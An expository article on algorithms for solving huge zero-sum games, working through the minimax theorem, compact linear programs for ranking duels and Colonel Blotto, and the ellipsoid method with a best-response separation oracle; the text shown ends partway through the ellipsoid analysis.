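# Computing near-optimal strategies in very large zero-sum games: the ellipsoid method and follow the perturbed leader

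## The problem: finding near-optimal play when the strategies cannot be listed

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice, and the two choices together determine a payoff from player 2 to player 1, which player 1 tries to maximize and player 2 tries to minimize. Mathematicians have known since 1928 what best play in such a game is, and a computer finds it quickly when each side has a few hundred options. The computation becomes difficult when there are millions or trillions of options, as there are when a single option is a complete ranking of ten web pages or a complete division of an army. The ellipsoid method and follow the perturbed leader can both handle such games. They differ most in how the amount of computation they need grows as the user demands more accuracy.

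A pure strategy is one complete choice open to a player. In rock-paper-scissors each player has three. Score a win for player 1 as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0, and the whole game fits in a 3-by-3 table of payoffs:

| Player 1 plays | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 | ½ |

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Roth (2021), in *The Minimax Theorem and Equilibria of Zero Sum Games*, uses this game (with scores twice as large) to show why the probabilities matter. Suppose player 2 must announce her mixed strategy in advance, and she chooses rock with probability 2/3 and paper with probability 1/3. Player 1 replies with paper and expects 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × ½ = 5/6. Rock or scissors would earn him only 1/3 on average. If she had announced equal probabilities, every reply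 would have earned ½ on average. Player 1 never needs to randomise his reply, because an average of several payoffs cannot exceed the largest of them.

A(i, j) is player 1's payoff when he plays i and player 2 plays j, and p and q are their mixed strategies. If player 1 has to announce p first, the left-hand side below is the highest expected payoff he can guarantee. If player 2 has to announce q first, the right-hand side is the lowest expected payoff she can hold him to.

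maxₚ minⱼ Σᵢ pᵢ A(i, j) = min_q maxᵢ Σⱼ A(i, j) qⱼ

The left side is no larger than the right, because announcing first only gives information away. The two sides are equal by the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem is not obvious. According to Roth, Émile Borel had proved it for 5-by-5 games and thought it false for larger ones. The number that both sides equal is the value of the game, the expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can stop him from exceeding. Rock-paper-scissors has value ½.

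An ε-minimax strategy is a mixed strategy whose guaranteed payoff is within ε of the value of the game. If player 1 plays rock with probability 0.4, and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each, his expected payoff is 0.5 against rock, 0.45 against paper and 0.55 against scissors. His guarantee is therefore 0.45, and since the value is 0.5, the strategy is 0.05-minimax. With payoffs between 0 and 1, ε is a fraction of the payoff range, so in a game with stakes between 0 and 1,000 dollars, an error of one dollar corresponds to ε = 0.001.

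### Von Neumann's linear program

A linear program is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. In October 1947 George Dantzig, who was then developing the subject, explained his ideas to von Neumann and got in return what he remembered as an "eye-popping" lecture on their connection with games, a story that von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, retells. For player 1 the program is:

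maximise U
subject to Σᵢ pᵢ A(i, j) ≥ U for every pure strategy j of player 2,
Σᵢ pᵢ = 1 and every pᵢ ≥ 0.

Each inequality keeps U at or below what p earns against one particular reply, so the largest feasible U is the best guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors there are four variables (three probabilities and U) and three payoff constraints:

½ p(rock) + p(paper) ≥ U
½ p(paper) + p(scissors) ≥ U
p(rock) + ½ p(scissors) ≥ U

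Adding the three inequalities gives 1.5 ≥ 3U, so U cannot exceed ½, and equal probabilities achieve ½. Player 2 has a corresponding program, which minimises W subject to Σⱼ A(i, j) qⱼ ≤ W for every i. The two programs are duals, so they have the same optimum, which proves the minimax theorem.

Linear programming solves games whose strategies are few enough to list. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the input. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations may still grow with the number of digits in the data. In November 2026 OpenAI removed this limitation with a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Kalai (2026) describes this and other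 advances in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*.

That does not help if there are too many variables and constraints. Player 1's program has one variable for each of his pure strategies, plus U, and one payoff constraint for each of player 2's pure strategies. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) notes that an exponentially large program cannot be written down in polynomial time.

Games of this size can be simple to describe. *Dueling algorithms* (Immorlica, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) studies a ranking duel between two search engines. A user wants one page, drawn from a known probability distribution, and the engine that ranks it higher wins. With ten pages, ten numbers describe the game, yet each engine has 10! = 3,628,800 rankings to choose from, and the full payoff table has about 13 trillion entries. With twenty pages there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings. Colonel Blotto, a game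 that Borel introduced in 1921, presents the same difficulty. Two commanders divide their troops among battlefields, and each battlefield goes to whoever sent more. *From Duels to Battlefields* (Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016) gives the number of ways to divide n troops among k battlefields as C(n + k − 1, k − 1). For 100 troops and 10 battlefields that is C(109, 9), about 4.3 trillion, so with equal armies the program has about 4.3 trillion variables and as many constraints, although the rules can be written as one payoff table per battlefield, with 102,010 numbers in total.

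In some games, only one player has a very large number of strategies. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky, 2017) studies a game in which player 1 hides an object in one of n boxes. Player 2 chooses an order and opens the boxes until she finds the object, paying a known cost for each box she opens. With ten boxes, the hider's linear program has 11 variables but 3.6 million payoff constraints, one for each order.

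### What an algorithm may use, and what it must return

The payoff table is too large for any algorithm to read in full, so algorithms need another way to access the game. They are usually assumed to have a best-response oracle, a routine that takes the opponent's mixed strategy and returns a pure strategy with the highest expected payoff against it (for player 2, the lowest expected payoff to player 1). In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) specify the input as a list of the pure strategies with non-zero probability, each with its probability. They add a second routine that returns the payoff for any pair of pure strategies. A best response can be easy to find even among exponentially many candidates. In the box game, for example, the searcher only has to sort the boxes by probability divided by cost.

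The same oracle can check a claimed solution. Suppose we are given mixed strategies p and q as short lists. One call for player 2 finds the best reply to p, which gives the payoff p guarantees. One call for player 1 finds the most that player 1 can earn against q. The value of the game lies between these two figures, so if they differ by at most ε, both strategies are ε-minimax, and we can confirm this without knowing the value. For the 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 strategy above and an opponent who plays with equal probabilities, the figures are 0.45 and 0.5.

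Definitions of near-optimal play vary slightly, which matters when comparing results. Hazan and Koren, like Roth, call (p, q) an ε-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies alone. The payoffs that p and q guarantee may then differ by up to 2ε, so an ε-equilibrium gives, in general, 2ε-minimax strategies. Hellerstein and colleagues mostly measure error as a factor, requiring a guarantee within a factor of 1 + ε of the value. This differs from an additive requirement when the value is small compared with the payoff range.

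The size of the output is a problem too, because a mixed strategy over 4.3 trillion divisions could be 4.3 trillion numbers long. Lipton and Young proved in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* that near-optimal play never needs such a list. If the opponent has c pure strategies, then some list of k ≥ ln(c)/(2ε²) pure strategies, played with equal probability and with repeats allowed, comes within ε of the value. Their proof draws k pure strategies at random from an optimal mixed strategy. Against any fixed reply, the chance that the list falls short of the value by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²), which is less than 1/c for k above the bound. The expected number of replies that make the list fall this far short is therefore below one, so at least one list of length k has no such reply.

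For the Blotto game with 100 troops on each side, 1,455 divisions are enough for ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.000001 the bound rises to about 14.5 trillion, which is more than the total number of divisions, so it is useless. Guaranteeing a short list for very accurate play requires using the structure of the particular game. Ahmadinejad and colleagues do this for Blotto, showing that an exactly optimal strategy needs only polynomially many divisions.

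An algorithm may also return a procedure that samples one pure strategy with the right probabilities, which is how Immorlica and colleagues define a solution. That is enough for playing, since a search engine has to produce only one ranking per query. Verifying the guarantee is less convenient for an outsider, because the oracle takes a list as input and a list of samples only approximates the strategy.

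### What accuracy costs

Accuracy dependence is the way the running time grows as ε shrinks. It is polylogarithmic if the time grows as a power of log(1/ε), and polynomial if it grows as a power of 1/ε. The first kind of method pays a modest extra amount for each further correct decimal digit. A method with 1/ε² steps pays a hundred times as much for each further digit. Going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.000001 has these effects:

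| Steps grow as | Factor by which they increase |
|---|---|
| log(1/ε) | 6 |
| log(1/ε) cubed | 216 |
| 1/ε | 100,000 |
| 1/ε² | 10,000,000,000 |

If each step takes one millisecond and we ignore constants, 1/ε² steps take a tenth of a second at ε = 0.1 and about 32 years at ε = 10⁻⁶.

The exponent on 1/ε can sometimes be reduced. For games given as an explicit matrix, *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2025) reduces the number of times an algorithm needs to multiply the matrix by a player's mixed strategy. The number had stood at 1/ε for two decades, and the paper lowers it to 1/ε^(8/9), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is still polynomial in 1/ε. Each multiplication also handles a vector with one entry per pure strategy, so the result does not carry over directly to games whose strategies cannot be listed.

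A method whose running time is polylogarithmic in 1/ε can still be slower than one that is polynomial in 1/ε. Elbassioni, Makino and colleagues, in *On Randomized Fictitious Play for Approximating Saddle Points Over Convex Sets*, describe a long line of research that gives up polylogarithmic dependence on ε to gain speed in the other parameters. Their own algorithm, for players who choose points from convex sets of dimension n and m, makes a number of calls that grows roughly as (n + m)⁶/ε². The bound they derive for the ellipsoid method in the same setting depends on 1/ε only through logarithms, but its leading term contains n¹⁰m¹⁰. These are worst-case bounds, and real runs may be much faster, but Hellerstein and colleagues call the ellipsoid method "extremely slow" in practice and include their version of it for theoretical interest only. If ε is a fixed constant such as 0.05, the simpler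 methods are usually faster.

An exact solution requires high accuracy. When the payoffs are fractions, the value and the probabilities in some optimal strategy are also fractions, so a close enough approximation can be rounded to the exact answer. This may require ε = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A method whose running time grows with log(1/ε) can reach that accuracy, but one whose running time grows with 1/ε² cannot, because 1/ε² would be 10²⁰⁰. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (2024) uses the ellipsoid method to solve large zero-sum games exactly.

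Small payoff differences are another reason. In the ranking duel, suppose there is a 10% chance that the user wants a page from a certain group. Moving that whole group to the bottom of every ranking in an optimal strategy lowers the guarantee by at most 0.1, because every other page keeps its place or rises. The result is still a 0.1-minimax strategy, but it would be useless to a search engine that needs to handle rare queries well.

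Errors can also grow when one algorithm runs inside another. Immorlica and colleagues bound the error of a strategy computed from approximate best responses, and their bound contains the cube root of the error in those responses. If the responses are accurate to one part in a million, the bound guarantees a strategy accurate to one part in a hundred at best, and other factors that grow with the size of the game weaken the guarantee further.

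An approximate answer is enough when the payoffs are themselves estimates. If every entry in the table may be off by 0.05, the value may be too, so there is no point in computing it to six decimal places. An approximate answer is also enough for many proofs. Lipton and Young apply their theorem with ε = 1/3 to a game between small logic circuits and test inputs. When circuits of size s are far too small to solve a given problem on every input of a given length, they obtain a collection of 9s inputs on which each such circuit gets at least one in six wrong.

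Both methods below need a best-response oracle for each player and a description of the game with few variables. The ellipsoid method finds ε-minimax strategies in a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of those variables and in log(1/ε). Follow the perturbed leader finds them in a number of steps that grows with 1/ε², and each step requires little more computation than one oracle call per player.

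## Writing the game with few variables

In the ranking duel with ten pages, each search engine can choose among 3,628,800 rankings. But its rival's chances of winning depend only on how often each page lands in each position, which 100 probabilities describe. Colonel Blotto can be simplified similarly. Preparing a game this way takes four steps.

1. Map each pure strategy to a vector with few coordinates.
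2. Find a matrix M such that player 1's payoff is xᵀMy whenever his vector is x and player 2's is y. This is a bilinear form of the game, because the payoff is linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x.
3. Find a best-response routine, which takes a weight for each coordinate and returns the pure strategy whose vector has the largest weighted sum.
4. Find a way back, a procedure that turns an average of vectors into a mixed strategy with that average.

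If the two players draw their vectors independently at random, the expected payoff depends only on the two average vectors, because the payoff is linear in each vector. The average vectors a player can produce form a convex set called the strategy polytope, whose corners are vectors of pure strategies. If each coordinate is 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of that event, called a marginal.

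Every finite game has a bilinear form with one coordinate per pure strategy and the payoff table as M. When there are too many strategies to list, that form is unusable, and the task is to find one with few coordinates.

Immorlica and colleagues set out a version of these steps for duels in which step 3 requires a short list of linear inequalities that defines the polytope. Ahmadinejad and colleagues showed that a best-response routine is enough. A short list is still worth looking for first, because it lets a single linear program solve the game exactly.

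### The ranking duel

A ranking of n items becomes an n-by-n table with a row for each item and a column for each position. The entry x(i, j) is 1 if item i is in position j, and 0 otherwise. Every row and every column contains exactly one 1, which makes the table a permutation matrix. If the user wants item i with probability d(i), player 1's chance of winning, with ties counting half, is

Σᵢ d(i) Σⱼ x(i, j) [½ y(i, j) + Σₖ₍ₖ>ⱼ₎ y(i, k)].

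The square bracket is the chance that player 2 puts item i lower than position j, plus half the chance that she puts it in the same position. The formula is linear in x and in y. When both positions are for item i, the corresponding entry of M is d(i) if player 1's position is higher and d(i)/2 if the positions are equal. All other entries are 0.

A weighted average of permutation matrices is doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and every row and column adds up to 1. Conversely, by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. The strategy polytope is therefore exactly the set of doubly stochastic matrices. Describing it takes 20 equations and 100 sign conditions when there are ten pages.

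Three equally likely items are enough to show why the players have to randomise. The ranking 231 puts item 2 first, item 3 second and item 1 last. Against 123, it places items 2 and 3 higher and item 1 lower, so it wins with probability 2/3. In the same way, 312 beats 231, and 123 beats 312, each with probability 2/3. Every ranking loses to some other ranking. With n almost equally likely items, the ranking by popularity loses about 1 − 1/n of the time to the same ranking with the most popular item moved from first place to last, as Immorlica and colleagues point out.

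Player 1 can choose among 123, 231 and 312 with equal probability. Each item is then in each position with probability 1/3, so all nine marginals are 1/3. If player 2 puts an item first, she ties on it a third of the time and wins otherwise. Counting a tie as half a win, she wins on that item with probability 5/6. The probability is 1/2 for the item she puts second and 1/6 for the item she puts last. Any ranking uses each position once, so she always earns (5/6 + 1/2 + 1/6)/3 = 1/2. Player 1 therefore guarantees 1/2, which is the value of the game. He would do equally well choosing among 132, 213 and 321 with equal probability, because they produce the same nine marginals.

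For marginals that are not all equal, finding the best reply takes a little more work. Suppose player 1's marginals are these:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Item 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Item 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For each item and each position, player 2 computes her chance of winning if the user wants that item:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
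|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Item 2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Item 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

She must pick one entry from each row and each column so that the total is as large as possible. This is the assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve in O(n³) steps. The largest total is 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.10 = 1.60, given by the ranking 231. She wins with probability 1.60/3 ≈ 0.533, so player 1's marginals guarantee him a win probability of about 0.467.

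The following procedure turns the table of marginals back into a mixed strategy. It finds a ranking whose entries in the table are all positive, gives it a probability equal to the smallest of those entries, subtracts that amount from each of them, and repeats until every entry is zero. In the example, 123 uses the three entries of 0.5 and gets probability 0.5. The remaining entries give 312 probability 0.3 and 231 probability 0.2. The theorem guarantees that such a ranking exists in every round, because the remaining rows and columns still have equal sums. Each round turns at least one entry into zero, so a table for ten pages, which has 100 entries, needs at most 100 rounds.

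Turning a point of the polytope back into a strategy can be simpler than that. Immorlica and colleagues also study a hiring duel, in which two employers each interview their own n candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The employer with the better hire wins. With ten candidates, a pure strategy consists of 55 yes-or-no decisions, one for each round and each rank that the current candidate may have among those seen so far, so there are about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ pure strategies. The polytope has only 55 coordinates, each the probability that the employer hires in round i and that the candidate hired ranks j-th so far. The employer reaches round i with probability qᵢ, and the candidate then ranks j-th with probability 1/i, so the coordinate cannot exceed qᵢ/i. This condition essentially defines the polytope. To play a point of it, an employer who sees such a candidate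 hires with probability equal to the coordinate divided by qᵢ/i.

### Colonel Blotto

Each player divides a fixed number of troops, in whole units, among k battlefields. A table uᵢ(s, t) gives player 1's payoff on battlefield i when he sends s troops and player 2 sends t. His total payoff is the sum over battlefields. In the standard game the larger force wins the battlefield's value and a tie splits it, but the method of Ahmadinejad and colleagues works for any tables.

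Let x(i, s) be the probability that player 1 sends s troops to battlefield i. With 100 troops and 10 battlefields, there are 10 × 101 = 1,010 of these marginals, instead of a probability for each of the 4.3 trillion ways to divide the troops. The expected payoff is Σᵢ Σₛ Σₜ x(i, s) y(i, t) uᵢ(s, t), so M contains the payoff tables.

To find a best response to y, player 1 first computes what s troops would earn him on battlefield i, which is wᵢ(s) = Σₜ y(i, t) uᵢ(s, t). He then has to split his army so that the sum of these earnings is as large as possible. Dynamic programming does this one battlefield at a time. Let D(i, m) be the most that m troops can earn on the first i battlefields. Some number s of them goes to battlefield i and the rest to the earlier ones, so

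D(i, m) = max₀≤ₛ≤ₘ [D(i − 1, m − s) + wᵢ(s)].

As a small case, take three troops each on three battlefields worth one point apiece, and suppose player 2 sends her whole army to one battlefield chosen at random. On each battlefield player 1 expects 1/3 from sending nobody, 2/3 from sending one or two troops, and 5/6 from sending three. The table fills up row by row:

| Troops available | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
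|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Battlefields 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| All three | 1 | 4/3 | 5/3 | 2 |

The last entry comes from placing one troop on the third battlefield and two in total on the other two. Tracing the choices backwards gives the division (1, 1, 1), which earns 2 points out of 3. For 100 troops and 10 battlefields, filling the table takes at most 51,510 additions.

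### Solving the game exactly with a compact linear program

In the ranking duel, a short list of linear conditions defines the polytope. When both players' polytopes can be described this way, linear programming duality turns the game into a linear program of moderate size, called a compact linear program.

Fix player 1's point x, and suppose that the inequalities wⱼ·y ≥ bⱼ, for j = 1 to m, define player 2's polytope. She wants the y in it that makes xᵀMy smallest. Choose a multiplier λⱼ ≥ 0 for each inequality so that Σⱼ λⱼwⱼ = Mᵀx. Then for every y in her polytope,

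xᵀMy = Σⱼ λⱼ(wⱼ·y) ≥ Σⱼ λⱼbⱼ.

The multipliers therefore prove that x guarantees at least Σⱼ λⱼbⱼ. By duality, the best multipliers prove the whole of what x guarantees, with no gap. The equation that links λ to x is linear in both, so player 1 can choose them together:

maximise Σⱼ λⱼbⱼ
subject to x in player 1's polytope, Σⱼ λⱼwⱼ = Mᵀx and every λⱼ ≥ 0.

The maximum is the value of the game, and the x that attains it is an optimal strategy. The program has one variable for each coordinate of x and one for each of player 2's inequalities. Its constraints are player 1's inequalities, one equation for each coordinate of y, and the sign conditions. Immorlica and colleagues prove this as a lemma, but their printed program omits the condition λⱼ ≥ 0, which their proof uses. Without this condition the maximum is generally infinite, so any implementation has to include it.

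In the ranking duel there is one multiplier α(i) for each item and one multiplier β(k) for each position. They may be negative because they belong to equations instead of inequalities. Let g(i, k) be what player 1 expects to earn on item i if player 2 puts it in position k. The program maximises Σᵢ α(i) + Σₖ β(k) over α, β and doubly stochastic x, subject to α(i) + β(k) ≤ g(i, k) for every item and position. Every ranking uses each item and each position once, so player 1 earns at least this sum whatever ranking player 2 chooses. In the three-item game with all marginals at 1/3, g is 1/18, 3/18 and 5/18 for positions 1, 2 and 3. Setting β to these numbers and α to zero gives a total of 1/2, which proves the guarantee of 1/2 without checking individual rankings.

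With ten pages, the program has 120 variables and 120 constraints, not counting the sign conditions, while the program over rankings has about 3.6 million of each. An exact solver returns the game's exact value, so the user does not have to choose ε.

The derivation works only if player 2 wants to make player 1's payoff small, as in a zero-sum game. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (Pollatos and Kontogiannis, 2026) studies Blotto with separate payoffs for the two players, so that one player's gain need not be the other's loss. It shows that finding an approximate equilibrium, with a permitted error that shrinks as the game grows, is then PPAD-hard. This means it is at least as hard as finding equilibria of arbitrary two-player games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. The problem is PPAD-hard even with only two battlefields, when extra troops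 never hurt the player who sends them and each payoff rises in at most three jumps.

### Marginals that no mixed strategy produces

Blotto's 1,010 marginals also have to satisfy linear conditions. The obvious ones are that the probabilities on each battlefield add up to 1 and that the expected total equals the number of troops, but these are not enough. With two troops and two battlefields, for example, both conditions hold if battlefield 1 gets 0 or 2 troops with probability 1/2 each and battlefield 2 always gets exactly 1. But no mixed strategy has these marginals, because whenever battlefield 2 gets one troop, battlefield 1 must get the other. A linear program with only the obvious conditions could return such a point, together with a guarantee that no strategy can achieve.

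According to *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (Dziubiński, 2025), Beale and Heselden proposed in 1962 to approximate Blotto by a game in which the armies have the right size only on average. The version with divisible troops is now called General Lotto. If both armies have size 1 and the battlefield values vᵢ add up to 1, the solution is for each player to send to battlefield i an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 2vᵢ. If one battlefield has 60% of the total value, this amount ranges up to 1.2, so one time in six the player would have to send more troops than he owns. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) restates an earlier result that, with armies of size 1 and b ≤ 1, both players can use the General Lotto marginals and keep to their budgets on every draw if and only if no battlefield is worth more than b/2.

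Extra variables solve the problem when troops can't be split. *Fast and Simple Solutions of Blotto Games* (Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) represents each division of the army as a path through a graph. The point (i, t) means that the first i battlefields have received t troops in total, and an arrow from (i − 1, t) to (i, t + s) means sending s troops to battlefield i. Each division of n troops among k battlefields is then a path from (0, 0) to (k, n). With three troops on three battlefields, the division (0, 1, 2) is the path (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 3).

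A mixed strategy spreads one unit of probability over these paths, and the new variables are the amounts on the arrows. No amount can be negative, one unit must leave the start, and at every point in between, as much probability must arrive as leaves. The troublesome marginals from the example of two troops cannot satisfy these conditions, since a player who has used both troops on battlefield 1 has no arrow that sends another to battlefield 2. Adding up the amounts on the arrows that stand for s troops on battlefield i gives the marginal x(i, s).

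Recovering a mixed strategy from the probabilities on the arrows works much as it does for rankings. The procedure finds a path on which every arrow has positive probability, assigns the smallest of those probabilities to the corresponding division, subtracts it from each arrow on the path, and repeats. Each round reduces at least one arrow's probability to zero, so the mixed strategy uses at most as many divisions as there are arrows.

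The linear program represents player 2's replies through her own dynamic program. Behnezhad and colleagues introduce a variable D(i, m) for each entry of her table and replace each maximum with the inequalities D(i, m) ≥ D(i − 1, m − s) + wᵢ(s) for every s, where wᵢ(s) is now what player 2 earns from s troops. Player 1 then chooses his strategy to minimize her final entry. The D variables play the same role as the multipliers in the duality argument.

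The whole program has on the order of n²k variables and constraints. For 100 troops and 10 battlefields there are at most 51,510 arrows. The earlier algorithm of Ahmadinejad and colleagues works with the marginals alone and uses the ellipsoid method, at a cost that Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016), in *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game*, put at the order of n¹²k⁴. With 20 troops a side and 10 battlefields, that bound comes to 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The compact program took 3.6 seconds on a machine with a dual-core processor and 8 GB of memory:

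| Battlefields | Troops | Constraints, without sign conditions | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 against 20 | 3,595 | 3.6 s |
| 10 | 30 against 30 | 7,320 | 31 s |
| 20 | 25 against 30 | 12,595 | 52 s |
| 20 | 30 against 30 | 13,210 | 9 min 13 s |

The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a worst-case bound against measured times, but the older method was never practical. The size of the program does not determine the time: in the last two rows, the game with equal armies took ten times as long to solve as the one with slightly unequal armies, with almost the same number of constraints.

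Explicit formulas can't replace computation. Dziubiński gives formulas for many army sizes when all battlefields have the same value, but they leave out some cases, such as 7 troops against 5 on three battlefields. A computer solves that game immediately, since its payoff table has only 36 rows and 21 columns.

Behnezhad and colleagues also prove that no linear description of these flows can have far fewer constraints, even with extra variables. On the order of n²k arrows send more than half the army to one battlefield, and no path contains two of them. By a theorem of Mihalis Yannakakis, any linear description therefore needs at least as many constraints as there are such arrows. The number of constraints becomes a burden when players have several kinds of resource, such as money and staff. With c kinds, the program has on the order of n²ᶜk constraints, which is around a billion for 10 battlefields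 and 100 units of each of two kinds.

The compact program also does not solve the game with divisible troops. Cutting each army into small units and solving the resulting game can fail, however small the units are. Bichler and Ghosh found a two-battlefield example where the game in small units has an exact equilibrium, but one player can gain 1/12 of the total value by choosing an amount between two whole numbers of units. Such a move turns ties into wins, and making the units smaller does not remove the ties. Bichler and Ghosh give a different algorithm for the game with divisible troops, with a running time polynomial in 1/ε.

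Immorlica and colleagues use flows of the same kind for a duel between search trees. A binary search tree is a plan for finding an item in a sorted list, where each query shows whether the item is at the place queried, to its left or to its right. The player who needs fewer queries wins. The payoff is bilinear in the players' probabilities of finding item i at query j, but not every table of these probabilities comes from trees. With three items, for example, no tree finds item 1 at the first query and both of the others at the second. The additional variables record which stretch of the list is still open, how many queries the player has made and which item the player queries next. To turn a flow into a random tree, the player chooses the next query for each open stretch in proportion to the flow.

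Immorlica and colleagues had no such construction for the trees used in data compression, where the items may appear in any order. They knew no efficient way to decide whether a table of depth probabilities comes from a mixture of trees, so they used approximate best responses instead.

### Payoffs that marginals do not determine

Sometimes the second step fails because the marginals do not contain enough information to compute the payoff. For example, a candidate for the US presidency needs a majority of the electoral votes, and the expected number of votes matters much less. *Optimal Strategies of Blotto Games* (Behnezhad, Blum and colleagues, 2019) treats winning a majority as a separate objective.

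The difference already appears with three battlefields of equal value. Suppose player 2 sends 1, 3 and 5 troops to them, and player 1 has six troops. Player 1 could mix equally over (0, 2, 4), (2, 4, 0) and (4, 0, 2), or equally over (0, 4, 2), (2, 0, 4) and (4, 2, 0). Both strategies send 0, 2 or 4 troops to each battlefield with probability 1/3 each, so their marginals are identical, and both win one battlefield on average. The first wins two battlefields when (2, 4, 0) is drawn, so it wins a majority with probability 1/3. The second always wins exactly one, so it never wins a majority. So no function of the marginals, bilinear or otherwise, can give the probability of winning a majority.

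A larger set of coordinates may work for such a game, but no efficient method works for every game. Behnezhad and colleagues show that if the payoff can be any efficiently computable function of the two divisions, finding an optimal strategy is complete for exponential time, so no algorithm solves all such games in polynomial time.

### Polytopes with no short description

A game can also have a short bilinear form and a fast best-response routine even though its polytope has no short description. Ahmadinejad and colleagues construct one, the matching duel. Two websites each pair up the same set of users, and every possible pair has a weight that measures how well the two people suit each other. A randomly chosen user prefers the site that put them in the pair with the higher weight.

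The coordinates are the probabilities that a site makes each pair, and the payoff is bilinear in them. A best response is a perfect matching of maximum total weight, which can be found in polynomial time. The ranking duel is the special case in which items pair only with positions, and its polytope, the set of doubly stochastic matrices, has a short description. Thomas Rothvoss proved in 2014 that when any user may pair with any other, every linear description of the polytope is exponentially long, even with extra variables. The flow formulation used for Blotto therefore has no short counterpart here, and a solver has to rely on the best-response routine alone.

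## The ellipsoid method when one player has few strategies

The ellipsoid method needs only a best-response routine. It is easiest to follow in a game where player 1 has a small number n of strategies and only player 2 has exponentially many. In the box game, for example, the hider chooses one of n boxes and the searcher chooses the order in which to open them. The payoff is the fraction of the boxes' total cost that the searcher pays, so it lies between 0 and 1.

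Games of this shape also arise in algorithm design. Hartline, Johnsen and Shah (2024), in *Subgame Optimal and Prior-Independent Online Algorithms*, study a skier who must decide each day whether to keep renting skis or buy them, without knowing how many good days are left. Player 1 picks the probability of good weather from a short list. Player 2 picks a rule that gives a decision for every possible weather history, and there are far too many of these rules to list. The payoff is the ratio of the rule's expected cost to the lowest expected cost for a skier who knows the probability.

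### The best reply as a separation oracle

In such a game, von Neumann's linear program for player 1 has n + 1 variables, which are his n probabilities and the guarantee U. It has one payoff constraint Σᵢ pᵢ A(i, j) ≥ U for each pure strategy j of player 2. The ellipsoid method works without a list of these constraints. It tests one point at a time using a separation oracle, a routine that takes a point and either confirms that it lies in a given convex set or returns a linear inequality that the set satisfies and the point violates.

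Player 2's best-response oracle can check whether a point (p, U) satisfies all the constraints and, if it doesn't, find a violated one. If some pᵢ is negative, the violated inequality is pᵢ ≥ 0. Otherwise, the oracle finds player 2's best reply j* to p, which gives player 1 an expected payoff of g. If g ≥ U, the point satisfies every payoff constraint, because all other replies give player 1 at least g. If g < U, the point violates the constraint for j*. In the box game with ten boxes, this means sorting ten ratios and comparing one number with U instead of checking 3.6 million inequalities.

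The ellipsoid method needs a feasible region with positive volume. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the feasible region lies in a hyperplane of the (n + 1)-dimensional space and has zero volume. Before starting the method, we therefore replace the last probability by 1 minus the others, which removes the equation and leaves n variables.

### One step of the method

The method keeps an ellipsoid that is certain to contain the points it is looking for, and shrinks it. An ellipsoid with centre c and matrix P is the set of points x with

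(x − c)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − c) ≤ 1.

The starting ellipsoid is a ball of radius R, so P is R² times the identity matrix. A ball of radius √2 around the origin is large enough here, because the vector of probabilities has length at most 1 and U lies between −1 and 1.

In each step the separation oracle tests the centre, and there are two outcomes.

- The centre violates an inequality. Every feasible point lies on one side of a plane through the centre parallel to that inequality's boundary, so the method keeps that half of the ellipsoid.
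- The centre is feasible. Player 1 can then guarantee at least the centre's U, and the method keeps the half with larger U.

In both cases the kept half consists of the points with aᵀx ≤ aᵀc for some vector a. The next ellipsoid is the smallest one that contains this half:

b = Pa / √(aᵀPa)
new centre = c − b/(n + 1)
new matrix = n²/(n² − 1) × (P − 2/(n + 1) × bbᵀ).

A linear change of coordinates turns any ellipsoid into a unit ball and leaves ratios of volumes alone, so it is enough to see what the formulas do to a ball. They squeeze it to n/(n + 1) of its width in the direction of the cut, and stretch it by n/√(n² − 1) in each of the other n − 1 directions. The volume therefore changes by the factor

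n/(n + 1) × (n²/(n² − 1))^((n−1)/2).

Since 1 + t ≤ eᵗ for every t, the first part is at most exp(−1/(n + 1)) and the second at most exp(1/(2(n + 1))), so their product is at most exp(−1/(2(n + 1))). *Convex Optimization* (2014) proves the slightly stronger bound exp(−1/(2n)). With ten variables, each step removes just under 5% of the volume.

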